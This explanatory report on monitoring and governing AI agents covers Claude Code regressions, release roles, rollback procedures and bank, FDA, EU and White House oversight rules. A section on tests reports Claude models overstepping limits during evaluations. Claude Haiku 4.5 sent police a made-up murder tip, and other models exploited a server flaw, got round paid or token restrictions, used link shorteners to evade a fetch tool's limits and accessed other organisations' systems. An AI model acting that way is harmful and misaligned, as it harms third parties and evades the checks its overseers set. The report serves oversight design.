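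The error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, which typical short tests don't include. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on the company's internal servers, and the other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed it even when they tested the public version, and needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

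The length limits were an instruction in the system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no regressions. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction immediately. The original evaluations had been too narrow, and running them more times might not have helped.

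The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

Anthropic plans to have more employees use the exact version that the public uses. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence will get longer trials and a gradual release. The measures it announced in 2025 concentrated on the systems that run the models, and might not have caught faults in a product built on top of them. Both accounts come from the company, but they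 include unflattering details, and in both, users noticed the decline before tests detected it.

### Tests can need monitoring too

Failures can also happen during tests. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness statement about a real, unsolved murder. It was in an automated exercise, making up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid sending forms.

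The tip went into police records, but the email announcing it went to spam, and nobody passed the tip on for investigation. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The company informed the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

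Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases. Claude models also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

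The false tip was easy to diagnose because the log contained the message and a gap in the instructions explained it. Anthropic had the log all along but did not find the problem for ten weeks. Keeping good records therefore counts as monitoring only if a person or program checks them.

Checking transcripts afterwards can be a huge task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR.

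Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software checked them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

If a test is supposed to run without internet access, any connection to an outside address is a fault, so ordinary network software can stop the test at once without anyone reading a transcript. Tests that need the live web are harder to protect because submitting a form may be part of the task. For these tests, the team can block form submissions in the browser tool by default and allow them only on websites whose owners have agreed to take part.

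## Who should test, who should monitor and who can stop a release

Software can block a form or a network connection automatically, but most decisions to release or withdraw a version need a person. The person who notices a problem often has no power to act on it. For example, OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had doubts about it. NIST's 2026 report on monitoring left open who should do the monitoring.

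### One team or two

A team that builds, tests and runs its own system learns fastest. When a customer complains that the September issue never arrived, the engineer who wrote the cancellation tool may remember immediately that it defaults to the end of the paid period. A separate monitoring team would have to work this out from the trace or ask the team that built the tool and wait for an answer. If a fault affects 3% of the publisher's 500 daily requests, it affects another 15 customers each day the team waits.

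But builders have reasons to excuse their own work. They may have promised a release date, and they know what they meant the agent to do, so they may read an ambiguous conversation generously. They also overlook cases. An engineer who never considered that a customer might want to leave later won't write a test for it.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose the builders miss a share p of serious faults, the reviewers would miss the same share working alone, and r is the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

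p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each group misses 20% of faults, the share that both miss depends on r, the correlation between their misses. It is 4% when r is 0, 12% when r is 0.5, and 20% when r is 1, in which case the review catches nothing new. Putting the reviewers in another department doesn't guarantee a low correlation, because both groups may still use the same test cases, automated grader and outdated policy document.

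US bank supervisors have dealt with this problem for years, because banks rely on statistical models to decide who gets a loan. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. OpenAI's testers apparently had the knowledge but lacked the standing to get the model changed.

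The agencies also consider the rigour of a review more important than where the reviewers sit in the organisation, so a small publisher wouldn't need a separate validation department. A colleague from another product could review the agent if they understood it, had no stake in the release date and could block the release.

### How people divide the work now

Little research examines how teams divide this work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents such as Claude Code at least weekly. They identified four forms of oversight: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning the task with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. These developers oversaw the agents as part of building the software, rather than leaving oversight to a separate team.

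The developers found the agents' code difficult to review, and their shortcuts included treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky if an agent also wrote the tests, since language models can write tests that enforce a fault instead of revealing it. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 used agents frequently, so the study can't show how common these habits are. The researchers expect less experienced people to have more trouble.

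Some agents have nobody in charge of them. Levy and Berger describe an aerospace company's legal department where the people who created an agent knew their field but had no training in keeping software reliable. The researchers believe departments such as logistics, purchasing and finance have the same problem, although they give no count. Their proposed checks would also confirm who is responsible for an agent after people change roles or teams.

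Neither study compared teams that separate building from approval with teams that don't. The argument for separation is therefore based on reasoning about incentives and on experience in fields such as banking. Nobody has measured how many failures separation would prevent in an agent like the publisher's.

### A shared record with separate authority

Separate approval doesn't require separate information. The publisher's builders and testers can use the same store of test cases, traces, scores and version numbers. The release software can then enforce a few rules:

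- Anyone may add a test case, but only the domain expert may change an agreed answer.
- The tester sets the thresholds before seeing the new version's results.
- Builders see every result on the development cases, but only the tester sees the held-back ones.
- Nobody may approve the release of a change they wrote.
- Any engineer on call may withdraw a version without asking permission.

These rules make it easier to stop a version than to release one. This is reasonable when the previous version still works, but not if the previous version has a security hole.

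A team also needs a way to make exceptions. The bank supervisors expect validation before a model's first use, but accept that a bank may have an urgent business need to use the model sooner. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Suppose a new consumer law takes effect on Monday and the publisher hasn't finished testing the version that applies it. The product owner could release that version on condition that an employee confirms every refund. The record should contain the reason, the owner's name and an end date, without which the exception may become permanent.

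*SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a similar separation for software that agents write from detailed specifications. The people or agents that produce the code would have no authority to release it, and the conditions for release would include a tested rollback procedure. The proposal provides for human sign-off but also allows independent verification agents to approve some steps. If those agents run on the same model as the coding agent, they may miss the same faults, and the correlation r could be high.

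### Eight roles and their handovers

The publisher could divide the decisions as follows. This is an illustration, and a small team would give several roles to one person.

| Role and main stage | Decision | Evidence needed | Handover likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product owner (design) | What the agent may do and how much error is acceptable | Customers' needs and the cost of each kind of failure | The tester receives a goal such as "handle cancellations well" with no pass mark |
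| Domain expert (design) | Which outcome is correct | Current policy and real conversations | The refund policy changes and nobody tells the people who maintain the tests |
| Risk and compliance (design) | Which actions to forbid and which need human approval | The law, contracts and past incidents | A rule stays in a policy document and never becomes a check in code |
| Data scientist (pre-production) | Which data and measures to use | Sampling method, quality of labels, margins of error | The live service lacks a field that was present in the test data |
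| Machine learning engineer (pre-production) | Which version to propose for release | Case-by-case comparison with the current version | The release notes mention a new prompt but not a changed tool |
| Tester (pre-production) | Whether the version has passed | Held-back cases and traces of failed runs | The product owner sees an average score but not the failures behind it |
| Platform or reliability engineer (runtime) | Whether to continue, restrict or roll back | Live checks, version history, a rehearsed rollback | An alert arrives without a list of recent changes |
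| Outside evaluator (before major releases and after incidents) | Whether the evidence supports the company's claims | Access to the system, its records and its staff | The findings arrive after the release, or nobody has to answer them |

Leest and colleagues found the reliability engineer's problem in their focus groups. Shared software can fix that handover by attaching the day's changes to every alert, but the domain expert's handover is harder to fix because the refund policy may change in a meeting that no engineer attends. The publisher could make whoever signs a new policy responsible for telling the tester, and require the tester to update the affected test cases before the policy takes effect.

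Most of the roles have duties at more than one stage. During design, the reliability engineer must specify which steps the system records. In pre-production, the product owner decides whether the benefits of a version that has passed justify its remaining risks, but can overturn a fail only through the recorded exception. At runtime, the domain expert reads the weekly sample of random conversations, the data scientist checks whether the automated grader still agrees with people, and the compliance officer decides whether an incident must be reported to a regulator.

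When the team improves the system, the product owner chooses which failures to fix first. The domain expert labels the failed cases, the machine learning engineer makes the repair, and the tester decides which cases to hold back. If one person does all of this, the tester's job is the most important one to give to someone else, because an engineer who chooses the cases, makes the repair and judges the result can overfit without noticing.

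### One alert from detection to rollback

Suppose the publisher's customers send about 50 requests an hour between 9:00 and 19:00. Ordinary code compares the end date in the agent's reply with the date the agent sent to the cancellation tool. The dates normally differ in 1% of conversations, often for harmless reasons. The alert goes off when they differ in at least four conversations in a batch of 50. If the rate stays at 1%, this will happen about once every two months. If the rate rises to 12%, the first batch has an 87% chance of setting off the alert.

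Version 42 passes its tests and a one-day canary release of only 25 conversations, too few to fill a batch. It starts serving everyone on Tuesday at 9:00.

| Time | Owner | Action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Monitoring software | Finds six mismatches in 50 conversations and alerts Priya, the reliability engineer on call | Immediate |
| 10:06 | Priya | Accepts the alert | 10 minutes, after which it goes to a deputy |
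| 10:20 | Priya and Tom, the tester | Read the six traces and find five real errors | 15 minutes, after which Priya rolls back anyway |
| 10:25 | Priya | Starts the return to version 41, including its prompt, tools and help pages | 5 minutes |
| 10:40 | Priya | Confirms that version 41 handles all new requests and passes unfinished conversations to employees | 15 minutes |
| 15:00 | Maria, the product owner | Has the wrong end dates corrected and the customers informed | Same day |
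| Thursday | Jonas, the machine learning engineer | Explains the cause and proposes a repair and a new test case | Two working days |
| Following week | Tom | Approves or rejects the repaired version | None |

Version 42 handles about 83 conversations before the rollback is complete, and at a 12% failure rate about ten of them go wrong. If Priya had needed Maria's permission and Maria had been in meetings until 15:00, about 27 more customers would have received a wrong date. Tom's decision has no time limit because version 41 is working, so a deadline would only rush the review.

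For the worst failures, even 40 minutes is too long. When the agent tries to cancel a subscription, the software can compare the account numbers. If the subscription doesn't belong to the customer in the conversation, the software can block the cancellation and switch off the cancellation tool immediately. A person then decides when to switch it on again.

Problems that cause no alert, like the false police tip in Anthropic's test logs, need owners and deadlines too. The publisher could require the domain expert to read each week's random sample by the following Wednesday, and remind the product owner if the expert hasn't.

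### When someone else provides the model

Priya can restore the publisher's own prompt, tools and help pages, but not an older version of a rented model that its provider has withdrawn. The provider and the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, each see only part of the system:

| | Model provider | Publisher as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Can usually see | Model weights, servers, updates, errors across many customers | Its own prompt, tools, customer accounts and complaints |
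| Usually can't see | Whether a cancellation had the right result | Which server answered or what changed inside the model |
| Can stop | The model or an update, for every customer | Its own agent, or a particular tool |

A changed prompt and a faulty server can have similar effects, so when Claude's responses got worse in 2025, Anthropic and its customers could each reasonably have suspected the other of causing the problem.

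According to the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies, a bank remains responsible for managing the risk of a model it buys, even if the seller keeps the code, data and method secret. The bank should learn as much as it can about how the model works, have someone validate it, and compare its output with real outcomes. The publisher can do much of this with its golden set and its records of completed cancellations, but it can't inspect the provider's servers or training data. Levy and Berger recommend recording such things as unknown, instead of assuming they are in order, and listing the evidence that would settle them.

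A contract can reduce the gap. The publisher might ask for fixed model versions, notice before the provider withdraws a version, a fingerprint with every response, and a contact who must answer within an agreed time during an incident. In return, it could send the provider failed conversations with customers' names removed. A small customer may not get these terms, so it also needs a way to manage without the model. At five minutes each, handling the 500 daily cancellations by hand would take about 42 hours of work a day, or six full-time employees. If the publisher has neither these staff nor a tested alternative model, it would struggle to stop the agent in practice, even if it has the authority to do so.

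### Rules for banks

The April 2026 guidance replaced SR 11-7, the US standard for bank models since 2011. Under SR 11-7, the people who validated a model were generally not those who built or used it, and had no stake in whether it passed. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, calls for a clear division of responsibilities and warns of conflicts of interest between model developers and validators. Internal auditors check whether the bank's whole process for managing models is rigorous, but don't normally repeat the validation.

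The guidance treats monitoring as part of the same work. A bank should keep checking whether a model performs as expected when the bank's products, customers or markets change, and have procedures for responding when it doesn't. But the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

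It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a model that predicts loan defaults but not an agent that discusses the loan with the customer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. PYMNTS reported in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) that by June examiners had begun to raise the subject during routine examinations.

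Later in the year, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for AI, which the administration calls "Super Intelligence". The framework is most relevant to generative and agentic systems. It covers who monitors a system, who is accountable for it, and what evidence shows that its controls still work. Stronger controls and more independent validation may be appropriate where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, the publisher's cancellation tool deserves more independent testing than the model that writes its emails. The framework guides examiners' judgement and does not prescribe one way for banks to divide the work.

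### Rules for medical devices and high-risk AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more direct control over releases, because many medical devices need its permission before sale. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For a sepsis warning system, the plan might allow yearly retraining on new hospital records, provided that the new model misses no more patients than the old one on a separate test set.

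The regulator thus approves the release gate in advance, and the manufacturer runs it. The manufacturer can then improve a model without a new review each time, but only through changes it can describe beforehand. A manufacturer that rents a language model can't write a plan for an update its provider hasn't announced.

In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must systematically collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, and use the data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 26 requires deployers, who supply some of the data, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The Act therefore requires providers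 and deployers to exchange information that the publisher would otherwise have to negotiate for. A system that scores people's creditworthiness is normally high-risk, but the publisher's cancellation agent probably isn't.

An amending law has delayed these duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law, now in force, moved the obligations for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the delay applies to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 72 is in a later chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules for classifying those systems are among the postponed sections, so Article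 72 should have little practical effect before December 2027.

### The White House accord

The developers of the largest models have made a voluntary commitment instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company would have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, a team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that independently assesses them, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

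Like the bank guidance, this has separate people operate the controls, check them and oversee the result. The White House announced dates for these steps on 3 December. The companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI) agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committees to first meet by the same day.

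An auditor who starts on the last permitted day may therefore wait a month for the standards. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. The companies also choose their own auditors, who may be reluctant to lose a client. Publicly traded companies face the same conflict with their financial auditors, but the law sets the standards and deadlines for those audits.

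A government evaluator would not depend on the companies for business but may face other pressures. PBS News' *AP sources* (November 2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, an independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. None of its four layers gives an auditor the power to block a release. An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it to the board committee, but the company still decides whether the model stays in service in the meantime.
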